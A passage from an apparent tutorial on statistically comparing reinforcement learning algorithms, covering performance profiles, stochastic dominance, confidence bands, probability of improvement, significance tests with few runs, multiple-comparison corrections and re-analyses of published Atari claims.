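The median of all runs is the score at which the curve passes a height of 50%. A's curve stays at exactly 50% from 0.60 to 0.70, so its median is the midpoint, 0.65. B's median is 0.75, which differs from the median of its task means, 0.80.

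If no score is negative, the area under the curve equals the mean. Each run contributes a strip of height 1/(MN) that reaches from zero to its score, and adding the strips gives the average. (If some scores are negative, the mean is this area minus the area above the curve to the left of zero.)

The area between two curves is therefore the difference between their means. B leads by an area of 0.10 below 1.5 and A leads by an area of 0.50 above it, so A's mean is 0.40 higher. A single run, the 7.00 on game 4, accounts for 0.33 of that 0.50 and appears as a long thin strip on the right of the graph.

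The optimality gap is the area above the curve, below the 100% line and to the left of the target. With a target of 1.0, it is 0.35 for A and 0.275 for B.

The IQM is twice the area between the vertical axis and the curve, measured between heights of 25% and 75%. For A this area is 0.35, so the IQM is 0.70. Agarwal and Castro describe the IQM in a caption as the area under the curve between the 25th and 75th percentile scores, but that would give about 0.4 for A.

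### Stochastic dominance

If one algorithm's true curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the first algorithm stochastically dominates the second. For random scores X and Y, this means that $P(X > \tau) \geq P(Y > \tau)$ for every τ, with a strict inequality for at least one. X then has the higher average, and still does after the same increasing function is applied to both scores. A reader who values very high scores and one who cares only about avoiding low ones would therefore both choose X.

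Such a result would settle many arguments about summary scores, but Agarwal and colleagues note that it is rare on benchmarks with many tasks. The condition must hold at every level, including the extremes, where one or two runs determine the height of the curve. A suite also contains easy games with very high scores and hard games with very low ones, so a single game can put an algorithm behind at one end even if it is better almost everywhere else.

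The same happens outside reinforcement learning. *Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019) re-analysed 510 comparisons between neural networks that label words in text, each trained with many seeds and settings. A test for stochastic dominance identified a winner in only five of the comparisons (0.98%).

They propose a looser condition, almost stochastic order. They pair the two algorithms' scores by rank, starting with the lowest, when both have the same number of runs. Their index is the share of the total squared difference that comes from pairs in which the supposed winner has the lower score. An index of 0 means full dominance and 0.5 means a tie. Their test also accounts for sampling error, and with it they found a winner in all 510 comparisons.

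This index doesn't suit scores without an upper limit. In the invented example, B is ahead in eight of the twelve pairs, A in three, and one is a tie. But the squared differences sum to 21.5 where A is ahead and 0.22 where B is ahead, so the index for A is 0.22 / 21.72 = 0.01. By this measure, A comes very close to dominating B, almost entirely because of the run that scored 7.00.

Papers sometimes claim dominance from a graph. *SACHI* (2026), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, argues that a curve above all others makes its method preferable under any utility function that rises with the normalised score. That is correct for the true curves, but the graph shows estimates. The argument also assumes that a given normalised score is worth the same in every environment, which a user who mainly cares about one of the five environments has no reason to accept.

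A higher curve also doesn't mean better results on every task. LOQO's profile was above all the others on the full set of test problems, but Dolan and Moré warned that this did not make it faster on every problem, and it was fastest on only about 58% of them. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* reports that its new method "overwhelmingly dominates" a scaled-up competitor at every score level, but a curve that pools 26 games can't show how many of them the method does better on.

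### Run scores or average scores

The older form of the curve in reinforcement learning uses one average per game and shows the share of games on which an algorithm reaches a given score. Bellemare and colleagues introduced it for Atari in 2012 as a generalisation of the median. In the invented example, this curve has only four steps per algorithm. Half of A's averages are above 0.5, compared with three-quarters of B's.

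With few runs, the average-score curve is biased. Suppose an algorithm scores 0 or 1 on a game with equal probability. Its true average is 0.5, so the game should never count as above 0.6. But the average of three runs exceeds 0.6 whenever at least two of them score 1, which happens half the time. With ten runs, the average still exceeds 0.6 17% of the time. The run-score curve has no such bias, because it estimates the chance that a single run exceeds 0.6. That chance is 50%, and the share of runs above 0.6 is 50% on average, however many runs there are.

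The run-score curve is also less sensitive to a single odd result. One run can change its height by at most 1/(MN), compared with 1/M for the average-score curve. With five runs on each of 26 games, these limits are 0.8 and 3.8 percentage points. If A's best run had scored 700 instead of 7, its run-score curve would stay the same below 7 and gain a strip one-twelfth high from 7 to 700. The area under the curve, which equals the mean, would still become very large.

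With a handful of runs, the run-score curve usually varies less from one experiment to the next as well. Its variance at level τ is

$$\frac{1}{M^2N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}F_m(\tau)\,\bigl(1-F_m(\tau)\bigr)$$

where $F_m(\tau)$ is the chance that a run on task m exceeds τ. The formula for the average-score curve has no N in the denominator and uses the chance that the average of N runs exceeds τ. More runs make that curve more stable only by pushing these chances towards 0 or 1, which takes many runs on games whose true average is close to τ.

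The two curves measure different things, however. To find out on how many games an algorithm's average score reaches human level, a reader needs the average-score curve and enough runs to make its bias small.

### What the bands cover

The band for A at a score level of 1.0 has zero width. All three runs on game 4 scored above 1.0 and none of the others did, so every resample gives exactly 25%. But one run on game 3 scored 1.00, and a new run on that game could easily score 1.01. The bootstrap shows no uncertainty whenever each game's runs all fall on the same side of a level, which will often happen with three runs per game.

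The bands are also pointwise: each level has its own 95% interval. The chance that the band contains the entire true curve is below 95%, just as intervals for eight algorithms are less likely to all be correct than any one of them is. The heights at neighbouring levels share most of their runs, which reduces this effect, but a claim such as "this algorithm is better at every level" still needs a band for the whole curve.

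Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, describe several of these simultaneous bands. The simplest extends the same distance above and below the curve everywhere:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), with 100 runs of an algorithm on one task, the band extends 14 percentage points on either side of the curve. A pointwise interval extends about 10 points at the middle of the curve and less towards the ends. Lourie and colleagues prefer a band that narrows at the ends, where a constant width is needlessly wide. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* also used mathematical bounds instead of the bootstrap, and plotted the distribution with the axes swapped, as scores against percentiles.

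The formula assumes that all n scores are independent draws from a single distribution, but a suite supplies a fixed number of scores from each game. This removes some of the variation, so the band is probably too wide. The band extends 15 percentage points on either side for the 78 scores of a three-run Atari 100k experiment, and 39 for A's twelve scores. A's true share at a level of 0.5 could therefore be anywhere from 28% to 100%.

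### What pooling hides

A profile puts the runs of all games into one pool and drops the labels. Here are three algorithms with four runs on each of two games:

| Algorithm | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Y | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Z | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 |

All three have the same profile, and therefore the same mean, IQM and optimality gap. But X and Y are good at different games, while Z is unreliable at both. The bands suggest that Z is unreliable, because its resampled curves vary a lot between 0.2 and 0.8, while those of X and Y don't vary at all. X and Y look the same in the graph, so distinguishing them requires a table of individual games, or a separate profile for each game if there are enough runs.

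### The horizontal axis

Pooling also makes the curve depend on how each game's scores were normalised. If the human reference on game 4 had been eight times as far above the random score, all the normalised scores on that game would be one-eighth as large, and A's would be 0.25, 0.375 and 0.875. B's curve would then never fall below A's, so B would appear to dominate A, even though A's average on game 4 would still be twice B's. Human references can differ by that much, and for Asterix the gap between the 2012 beginner's score and the later reference is even larger.

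The choice of scale affects what a reader notices. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 7, three-quarters of A's runs fall in the leftmost seventh of the graph. Cutting the axis off at 2.0 would make that region easier to read, but the visible area would then be 0.90 under A's curve and 0.96 under B's, the reverse of the order of their means.

Agarwal and colleagues also plot profiles on an axis stretched where there are many runs and compressed where there are few. This makes differences between typical runs easier to see, but areas no longer correspond to the mean or the IQM. They point out that this scale gives less weight to further gains at high scores, which may be wrong for hard games. Dolan and Moré used a logarithmic axis for a similar reason, since some of their solvers took up to 1,043 times as long as the fastest.

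### Profiles relative to the best method

A curve based on a fixed reference, such as a human score, stays the same when someone adds another algorithm to the graph. Dolan and Moré's original form doesn't have this property, because a new solver can change the best time. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, give an invented example with five problems and three solvers, called A, B and C. Dividing the times of B and C by the fastest time on each problem, first with solver A in the comparison and then without it, gives these ratios:

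| Problem | B, with A included | C, with A included | B, without A | C, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

With all three solvers in the comparison, C is within twice the best time on 60% of the problems and B on 40%. Without solver A, B is within twice the best time on all five problems and C still on 60%, although neither solver's times have changed. On problems 4 and 5, B is four times as fast as C, but A is so much faster that neither is within twice its time.

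Gould and Scott saw the same reversal with real solvers on 207 problems. Among three solvers, one called mi35 had the lowest curve for factors up to 5, but when they removed the leader, mi35 was the better of the remaining two. They suggest drawing a series of profiles and removing the best solver each time, which gives a ranking but requires several graphs.

Researchers still use this form to compare methods of training neural networks. The AlgoPerf benchmark measures how quickly a training method reaches a target on a set of tasks, and its score is the area under a relative profile. A new entry affects the other scores only if it is fastest on some task. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that the winner of one of AlgoPerf's two contests would have come eighth in the other. It would not have changed anyone else's score, because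 it wasn't the fastest on any task.

The choice of target also affects the ranking, because a method that narrowly misses the target gets no credit for that task. When Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) made every target 12% easier in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, one version of the Muon method rose from sixth place to first.

Normalisation can make performance profiles in reinforcement learning papers depend on competitors again. In *SACHI*, a score of 1.0 is the average of the best baseline in each environment, so a stronger baseline would shift every curve to the left. Over 80% of SACHI's runs exceed 1.0. The fair comparison for that figure is about 50% rather than zero, because about half the runs of a method that only matched the best baseline would also exceed 1.0.

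#### Recht's test-based variant

Recht (2018), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning with Performance Profiles*, applied the relative form to Atari. Scores on different games have different scales, and the published results he used gave only means and standard deviations. He therefore defined a method's distance from the best one on each game as the negative logarithm of the p-value from Welch's t-test, with the best method's distance set to zero. The curve shows the share of games on which a method either has the highest mean or isn't clearly worse than the method that does.

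He compared DQN with Blob-PROST, a linear method that uses hand-designed features. Their curves crossed repeatedly, and he concluded that the two were effectively equivalent. When he compared Blob-PROST after 200 million training samples with DQN after 10 million, the curves were clearly separated.

Agarwal and colleagues object that this profile is biased, that it is more sensitive to outlying runs than a run-score curve is, and that the order of the methods depends on which others are in the comparison. The t-test also assumes normally distributed scores. Recht acknowledged that this assumption was wrong and asked researchers to publish the scores of individual runs. In the data that Tanaka and Mahmood later collected, many score distributions were indeed lopsided or had two peaks.

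They also object that methods 1% and 100% worse than the best would get the same value. This can happen, because a p-value depends on both the size of the gap and the precision of the measurement, so a tiny gap measured with many runs can have the same p-value as a large one measured with few. But the objection is overstated, since with equal noise and equal numbers of runs the larger gap gives a smaller p-value.

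DQN had only five runs per game, so the test would also miss many real differences, which weakens the conclusion that the methods are equivalent. And with only two methods, the curves lie on top of each other whenever each method wins about half the games by similar margins, so DQN and Blob-PROST could each be much better than the other on half of Atari and still produce Recht's graph.

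## Saying that one algorithm beats another

Intervals and profiles describe one algorithm at a time, but most researchers want to claim that one algorithm is better than another. Readers often test such a claim by checking whether the two intervals overlap. In the invented example, the interval for A's mean (0.91 to 2.13) overlaps the one for B's (0.86 to 1.14). That doesn't show that A and B are equally good, because two intervals can overlap even when the data clearly favour one algorithm.

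### Intervals on the difference

Suppose two independent averages each have a standard error of s. Their 95% intervals extend 1.96s on either side, so they overlap until the averages are 3.92s apart. But the difference between the averages has a standard error of only √2 × s, because the two errors are unlikely to be large in opposite directions at once. Its 95% interval therefore excludes zero when the gap exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s = 2.77s.

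A reader who concludes that two algorithms differ only when their intervals don't overlap is in effect testing at the 0.6% level instead of the 5% level. If a true difference is large enough that the interval on the difference excludes zero 80% of the time, this reader will detect it only 51% of the time.

The stratified bootstrap gives an interval on the difference in any summary score:

1. Within each task, draw N of A's runs with replacement and, separately, N of B's runs.
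2. Compute the summary score for both algorithms and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

If the runs are paired, the program draws pairs instead, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives code for this. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), which compares versions of an AI agent for machine learning engineering, resamples each version's runs separately and subtracts task by task. Subtracting cancels the difficulty of the tasks, which the paper says makes the intervals narrower, but the cancelling matters only if the bootstrap also resamples the tasks. Both algorithms then need the same draw of tasks. If the set of tasks is fixed, every resample contains the same tasks, so their difficulty doesn't widen the separate intervals either.

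In the invented example, A's mean is 0.40 higher than B's. The standard error of that difference comes from the variances of both algorithms on all four games:

$$SE = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{s_{A,m}^2+s_{B,m}^2}{N}} = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{7.15+0.37}{3}} = 0.40$$

The difference is about as large as its standard error. The bootstrap interval is about −0.1 to 1.1, and a t-interval, which allows for the poor estimate of the spread, is roughly −1.1 to 1.9. The runs are compatible with either a large advantage for A or an advantage for B.

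Game 4 accounts for about 98% of A's variance. Nine more runs of A on that game alone would reduce the standard error from 0.40 to about 0.22, if the spread stayed the same. Without game 4, B would be ahead by 0.13, with a standard error of 0.10.

Agarwal and colleagues computed intervals for differences in median scores on Atari 100k, using five runs per game. The interval for DrQ(ε)'s improvement over DER was 0.01 to 0.21, which excludes zero but leaves open whether the gain is negligible or large. The interval for SPR's improvement over DrQ was −0.09 to 0.18, so five runs could not establish which was better. SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more, so a paper reporting "no improvement" after ten runs would have been wrong.

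To show that two algorithms are about equally good, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and then show that the whole interval is within that margin. The interval for SPR and DrQ does not fit within any margin below 0.18.

### Probability of improvement

An interval on the difference in means still depends heavily on a few very high scores. An alternative, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest, is to ask how often a run of one algorithm beats a run of the other. With N runs of X and K runs of Y on a task, there are N × K comparisons between a run of X and a run of Y. If X scores higher in W of them and the scores are equal in T, and a tie counts as half a win, the probability that X beats Y on this task is

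$$\hat{p} = \frac{W + T/2}{NK}$$

Statisticians call the numerator the Mann–Whitney count. The probability of improvement is the average of $\hat{p}$ over all tasks. In the invented example, each game has 3 × 3 = 9 comparisons between a run of A and a run of B:

| Game | A higher | Equal | A lower | Probability that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 / 9 = 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 / 9 = 0.33 |
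| 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2.5 / 9 = 0.28 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7.5 / 9 = 0.83 |
| Average | | | | 0.44 |

By this measure B is slightly ahead, but 0.44 is well within the range expected by chance. If two algorithms have the same score distribution on a game, and ties are rare, the fraction for that game has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of (N + K + 1) / (12NK). With three runs each, the standard deviation is 0.25 for one game and 0.13 for the average of four. With five runs each on 26 games, the standard deviation of the average is 0.04, so the average would need to reach about 0.57 to stand out from chance.

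If both algorithms' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, a difference in means of Δ gives a probability of improvement of Φ(Δ / (σ√2)). This probability is 0.64 for a difference of σ/2, 0.76 for σ and 0.92 for 2σ.

Outside that special case, the probability of improvement doesn't measure the size of the gain. A's best run on game 4 could have scored 3.10 instead of 7.00 without changing the table. An algorithm that always scores 0.51 has a probability of 1.0 of beating one that always scores 0.50. The measure can even favor a less reliable algorithm with a lower mean. Suppose X scores 0.6 in four runs out of five and 0 in the fifth, while Y always scores 0.5. X beats Y 80% of the time, but its mean is only 0.48.

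An average of 0.5 can also mean either that the two algorithms are identical or that each always wins on half of the games. The average of 0.44 in the invented example includes 0.28 on one game and 0.83 on another. A paper should also report the individual values, at least in an appendix.

The measure doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose algorithms X, Y and Z each have three runs on one game. X scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, Y scores 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, and Z scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each in five of nine pairs of runs.

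### Where the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 come from

Agarwal and colleagues call an improvement statistically significant if the interval for its probability lies entirely above 0.5, and statistically meaningful if the upper end of the interval is also above 0.75. The 0.5 threshold follows from the definition, since two equal algorithms each win half the time, while 0.75 is a convention from another part of machine learning.

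In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) proposed a threshold of 0.75 for the probability of improvement. They measured how much results varied on two image tasks, two text tasks and one task of predicting which protein fragments bind to certain immune-system molecules. None of the tasks involved reinforcement learning. They also simulated comparisons between algorithms whose true probability of improvement they knew. The threshold separated chance fluctuations from improvements of the size that papers on such tasks usually report. They left the final choice of threshold to "community standards".

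Their rule worked fairly well in those simulations. With 50 runs per algorithm, it gave false positives about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of the improvements it should have found. A rule that required the average score to rise by as much as a typical published improvement missed about 90%. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that each algorithm needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of detecting a 0.75 probability that one algorithm beats the other. By the same formula, detecting a probability of 0.6 would take 181 runs per algorithm.

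With a handful of runs, the 0.75 rule is much weaker than it sounds, because it checks only whether the upper end of the interval is above 0.75. An interval of 0.52 to 0.90 passes, although the true probability could easily be 0.55, while a narrower interval of 0.60 to 0.74 fails. Fewer runs widen the interval, which makes it easier for the upper end to exceed 0.75. A researcher who wants to claim that an algorithm wins at least three times out of four should check that the lower end is above 0.75.

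Bouthillier and colleagues also meant the threshold for one task at a time. An average of 0.75 over a suite could come from an algorithm that always wins on half of the tasks and is no better on the rest. Even on a single task, the interval can be misleading. If all three runs of X beat all three runs of Y, every bootstrap resample gives a probability of 1.0 and the interval has zero width, but two equal algorithms produce a result this one-sided, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time.

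### The dispute over significance tests

In a significance test, the researcher computes a p-value and declares a difference if it is below a chosen level, usually 5%. Agarwal and colleagues advise against this and prefer intervals, which show how large the difference could be. They object that a test has only two outcomes and that people misread both. People often take "not significant" to mean "no difference", as could have happened with SPR and DER, and "significant" to mean "important", although with enough runs even a trivial difference will be significant.

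*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) takes the opposite position and calls checking for significance the first mandatory step towards reproducible science. Mathieu and colleagues, who designed the AdaStop procedure, also want tests. They argue that a second laboratory repeating the experiment should reach the same conclusion, which requires a known limit on how often the method declares a difference that doesn't exist. But a two-sided test only rejects the claim that two algorithms are equal, so they describe the one with the higher average as "most likely" better.

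A reader who only checks whether a 95% interval for the difference contains zero is running a test at the 5% level, and still gets a yes-or-no verdict. Agarwal and colleagues' criterion for a significant probability of improvement also reduces an interval to such a verdict. The objection is to reporting the verdict without the size of the difference, and a paper can easily report both.

The case for tests over intervals is strongest with three to five runs on a single task, because bootstrap intervals have a guarantee only for large samples. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the runs, has an exact limit on false positives with any number of runs, but only when testing whether the two score distributions are identical, as with AdaStop. The t-test has an exact guarantee for means, but only if scores are normally distributed.

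For a suite of tasks, intervals are the more practical choice. Mathieu and colleagues know of no proper guarantee for conclusions such as "better on 20 of 26 games". We can test whether two algorithms are equal on every game, because each would then win each game with probability one half, ignoring ties. Winning 19 of 26 games would give a two-sided p-value of 0.03. But rejecting that hypothesis doesn't show which algorithm is better overall. In the invented example, B wins three of four games and still has the lower mean.

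### What tests can detect with few runs

The Mann–Whitney test checks whether the probability of improvement on a task is further from 0.5 than chance would explain. It uses only the order of the scores, so, like the shuffling test in AdaStop, it can't reach the 5% level with three runs each, however large the gap between the algorithms. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to divide the runs between the algorithms:

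| Runs per algorithm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

A two-sided permutation test on the means has the same limits. On game 4 of the invented example, where A averages 4.00 and B averages 2.00, both tests give a p-value of 0.30, and Welch's t-test gives about 0.32.

Colas and colleagues compared six tests by simulation. They drew scores from normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and from 192 real runs each of the algorithms SAC and TD3 on Half-Cheetah. They then counted how often each test detected a true difference and how often it raised a false alarm. These are the detection rates for four of the tests when scores are normal and the true difference is one standard deviation:

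| Runs per algorithm | Welch's t-test | Mann–Whitney | Permutation | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 0% | 25% | 41% |
| 5 | 27% | 21% | 30% | 46% |
| 10 | 55% | 51% | 56% | 65% |
| 20 | 86% | 86% | 87% | 89% |

The bootstrap test looks best with few runs only because it gives positive results too easily, including when there is no difference between the algorithms. Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs per algorithm. This advice applies to single tasks, but bootstrap intervals for a whole suite need far fewer runs per task.

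They also advise against the permutation test below ten runs, because it gave too many false positives with fewer than five. This seems to contradict the exact guarantee that Mathieu and colleagues describe. The likely explanation is that the program didn't count arrangements that tie with the observed one. With three runs each, if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other, swapping the labels gives a difference in means of the same size. A correct count therefore gives a p-value of 0.10, and the test can never reject at the 5% level. A detection rate of 25% is possible only if the program left out ties. A permutation test that counts them controls the false positive rate with any number of runs when the distributions are the same.

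Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which was the most robust when its assumptions failed. It still gave false positives about 10% of the time when at least one algorithm had skewed scores, even in large samples. Where scores may not be normal, they suggest testing at the 1% level to keep the actual false positive rate below 5%.

When one algorithm had skewed scores and the other had symmetric ones, the Mann–Whitney test had a very high false positive rate, which rose with the number of runs. Colas and colleagues had given the two distributions equal medians, but a run from one could still have a better than even chance of beating a run from the other. The test was detecting this difference in the probability of improvement, so its results were wrong only as claims about medians. When both algorithms had skewed scores of the same shape, the Mann–Whitney test detected real differences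 more often than Welch's test. With 20 runs each and a difference of half a standard deviation, the detection rates were 63% and 40%.

Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose that one new idea in ten is a real improvement of one standard deviation, and that researchers test 100 ideas using Welch's test with five runs per algorithm. They will detect about 2.7 of the ten real improvements and get about 4.5 false positives from the other 90 ideas. More than 60% of their significant results will be wrong, even though the test's false positive rate is still 5%. With 80% power, 36% of their significant results would be wrong.

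#### Paired tests

The usual exact test for paired runs is the sign-flip test. If the two algorithms are equally good, each difference between paired runs could just as well have had the opposite sign, so the test compares the observed average difference with the averages from all $2^N$ combinations of signs, where $N$ is the number of pairs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^N$, which is 0.25 with three pairs, 0.06 with five and 0.03 with six. A paired comparison therefore needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level, while an unpaired test needs at least four runs per algorithm. The sign-flip test also assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero when there is no effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses the test on language models trained by reinforcement learning, points out that equal means alone do not satisfy this assumption.

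Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, shows how much the choice of test matters with three runs. He trained image and text classifiers in pairs with the same three seeds, with and without small changes to the training method. On the text task, the two changes raised accuracy by 0.64 and 1.03 percentage points. Welch's test gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003, while the sign-flip test gave 0.24 for both. (The exact minimum is 0.25, but he estimated the value from random sign flips.)

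Du presents the sign-flip test as a safeguard against claiming too much. But with three pairs it rejects every claim, including true ones, so its result provides no information about these changes. His experiments also can't show whether Welch's test was too optimistic, because he checked for false alarms by comparing each classifier with an identical copy trained on the same seeds, which gave differences of exactly zero.

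### Several comparisons at once

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no difference. If a paper compares its new algorithm with five equally good ones, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^5 = 0.23$$

If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 26 tests, one for each game of Atari 100k, is 74%. The number of tests grows quickly when a paper compares every pair of algorithms, since six algorithms make 15 pairs. Tests that share runs, such as five comparisons with the same new algorithm, aren't independent, so the chance of at least one false positive is usually somewhat lower than this calculation gives.

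The chance of at least one false positive across a set of tests is called the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of five tests is held to a 1% threshold. Holm's correction gives the same protection and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. If the five p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, while the first two are significant under Holm.

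Mathieu and colleagues use a step-down method that compares the largest difference between any two algorithms with the largest difference after shuffling the algorithm labels. Unlike the Bonferroni and Holm corrections, this method accounts for dependence between the tests.

All these corrections reduce power. Sixteen runs per algorithm give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation in a single test. With a Bonferroni correction for five tests, that chance falls to about 60%. Restoring it to 80% takes 24 runs per algorithm for five tests and about 32 for 26 tests.

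With few runs, correcting for multiple comparisons can make a significant result impossible. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses eight paired seeds and applies Holm's correction to six main comparisons. The smallest possible p-value, obtained when all eight differences have the same sign, is 2/256 = 0.0078. Multiplying it by six gives 0.047, just under 5%. With seven seeds, the result would be 0.094. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) uses seven shared seeds, tests several measures against several baselines on three benchmarks, and states that it doesn't correct its p-values. Its smallest possible p-value is 0.016, so a Bonferroni correction for four or more tests would leave nothing significant.

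Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *Probe with Participation Trophies* has 290 tests and applies Holm's correction within seven groups of 10 to 150 tests, then again over all 290. To be significant after the correction over all 290, the smallest p-value must be below 0.00017, which requires at least 14 pairs of runs. The paper acknowledges that its corrections cover only the tests it lists, not every earlier choice of protocol and hypothesis.

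Comparing whole learning curves also involves many tests at once. Colas and colleagues suggest declaring a difference if, for example, at least 50 of the last 100 evaluation points differ significantly. If the algorithms are equal, an average of five of those points will be significant at the 5% level, so the chance of reaching 50 is at most 5/50 = 10%. Testing each point at the 2.5% level lowers this limit to 5%, and the limit holds even though neighbouring points are strongly correlated.

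The easiest remedy is to make fewer comparisons. Researchers can choose one baseline and one summary score in advance for their main comparison, and report the others as exploratory. On a suite of 26 tasks, a single interval for the difference in IQM replaces 26 separate tests.

### Which evidence supports which claim

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A scores higher than B on this suite | An interval on the difference in IQM or mean that lies entirely above zero |
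| A run of A usually beats a run of B on the same task | A probability of improvement whose interval lies above 0.5, with the value for each task |
| A is better than B on one particular task | An interval on the difference in means, and Welch's t-test at the 1% level, with at least ten runs each and preferably 20 |
| A is better than each of several baselines | The same tests with Holm's correction, for comparisons chosen in advance |
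| A and B are about equally good | An interval on the difference that lies entirely within a margin chosen in advance |

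## What happened to published claims when they were re-analysed

Few published comparisons included evidence of this kind. Since 2017, several groups have checked whether the improvements claimed in well-known results hold, either by collecting the individual runs or by training new ones.

A re-analysis can reverse a claim by showing that the supposedly worse algorithm is better. It can confirm the claim but find a smaller gain than the paper reported. It can also leave the claim undecided, because the interval on the difference includes both zero and gains large enough to matter. An undecided claim has not been refuted, and twenty more runs might confirm it, but people easily lump it together with reversed claims as a result that didn't hold up.

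### Two different curves from one algorithm

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, ten times on Half-Cheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves were far apart. If the groups had been labelled as different algorithms, the gap would have looked like clear evidence that one was better. The reported test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, which is a false positive because both groups came from the same algorithm with the same settings.

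The p-value is hard to interpret. The caption calls the test an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution", which doesn't define a sample. With one score per run, there would be ten samples, and t = −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002, not 0.0016. The calculation therefore probably used many points along the learning curves, either pooling them as separate samples or testing at each point and averaging the results. Pooling would treat the points as independent, although they come from only ten independent runs and a run that is ahead after 500,000 steps is usually still ahead after 510,000. Averaging t-values and p-values doesn't produce a valid test either.

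The demonstration does not depend on the p-value. Elsewhere in the paper, five runs of the same implementation of TRPO on Half-Cheetah average 834 points with a standard error of 317, so the standard deviation across single runs is about 709. Two averages of five such runs will differ by more than 300 points half the time, and one time in twenty they will differ by more than 880 points, which is more than the average score.

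### Atari 100k

Agarwal and colleagues could draw their firmest conclusions on Atari 100k, where they had trained each algorithm 100 times per game. Two of the algorithms, DER and OTR, are versions of Rainbow. OTR had the higher published median, with both medians based on five runs per game. After the larger experiment, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that DER "may in fact be better". The published ranking was therefore unsupported and possibly wrong, but it was not clearly reversed.

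The published ranking of CURL above DER reversed on re-analysis, because it had depended on CURL's more generous scoring rule. CURL's published score came from 20 runs per game, more than for any of the other four algorithms in the case study, but extra runs don't remove bias caused by a scoring rule.

Much of SUNRISE's lead over DER also came from the scoring rule used for SUNRISE. Agarwal and colleagues did not retrain SUNRISE, so the size of any remaining advantage is unknown.

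SPR's advantage over DER held up once there were enough runs, while its advantage over DrQ was undecided with five.

These conclusions depend partly on how Agarwal and colleagues rebuilt the older methods. They found no public code for DER or OTR on this benchmark, so they wrote their own. To match DrQ and SPR, they also changed DER so that the agent adds up ten steps of actual reward, instead of 20, before relying on its own estimate of the rest. The reversal therefore shows that this version of DER beats CURL, but the original version may be somewhat better or worse.

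### Atari at 200 million frames

For the full-length benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues collected existing runs on 55 games. Most came from Dopamine, Google's library of reinforcement learning algorithms. The developers of M-IQN, DreamerV2 and another method supplied the rest. Most algorithms had five runs per game, but M-IQN had three and DreamerV2 had 11.

M-IQN's developers claimed a higher median score than Rainbow's. The intervals for the two medians overlap heavily, so the data neither establish nor refute the claim.

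C51 predicts the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only their average, and researchers generally considered it much better than DQN. But C51 also uses Adam, a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights). When DQN uses Adam too, its interval and performance profile overlap substantially with C51's. Some of C51's apparent advantage may therefore have come from comparing it with a DQN baseline that used an older optimiser. It is unclear from these data whether predicting the distribution also helps.

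Which algorithm does better sometimes depends on the score level. IQN, a later relative of C51, has more runs than Rainbow above every normalised score from 2 upward, but Rainbow has more runs above lower scores. Someone who wants human-level scores on as many games as possible might prefer Rainbow, even if IQN has a higher mean. The profiles of DreamerV2 and M-IQN cross several times below a score of 8, and DreamerV2's summary scores remain very uncertain even with 11 runs per game.

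### DeepMind Control Suite

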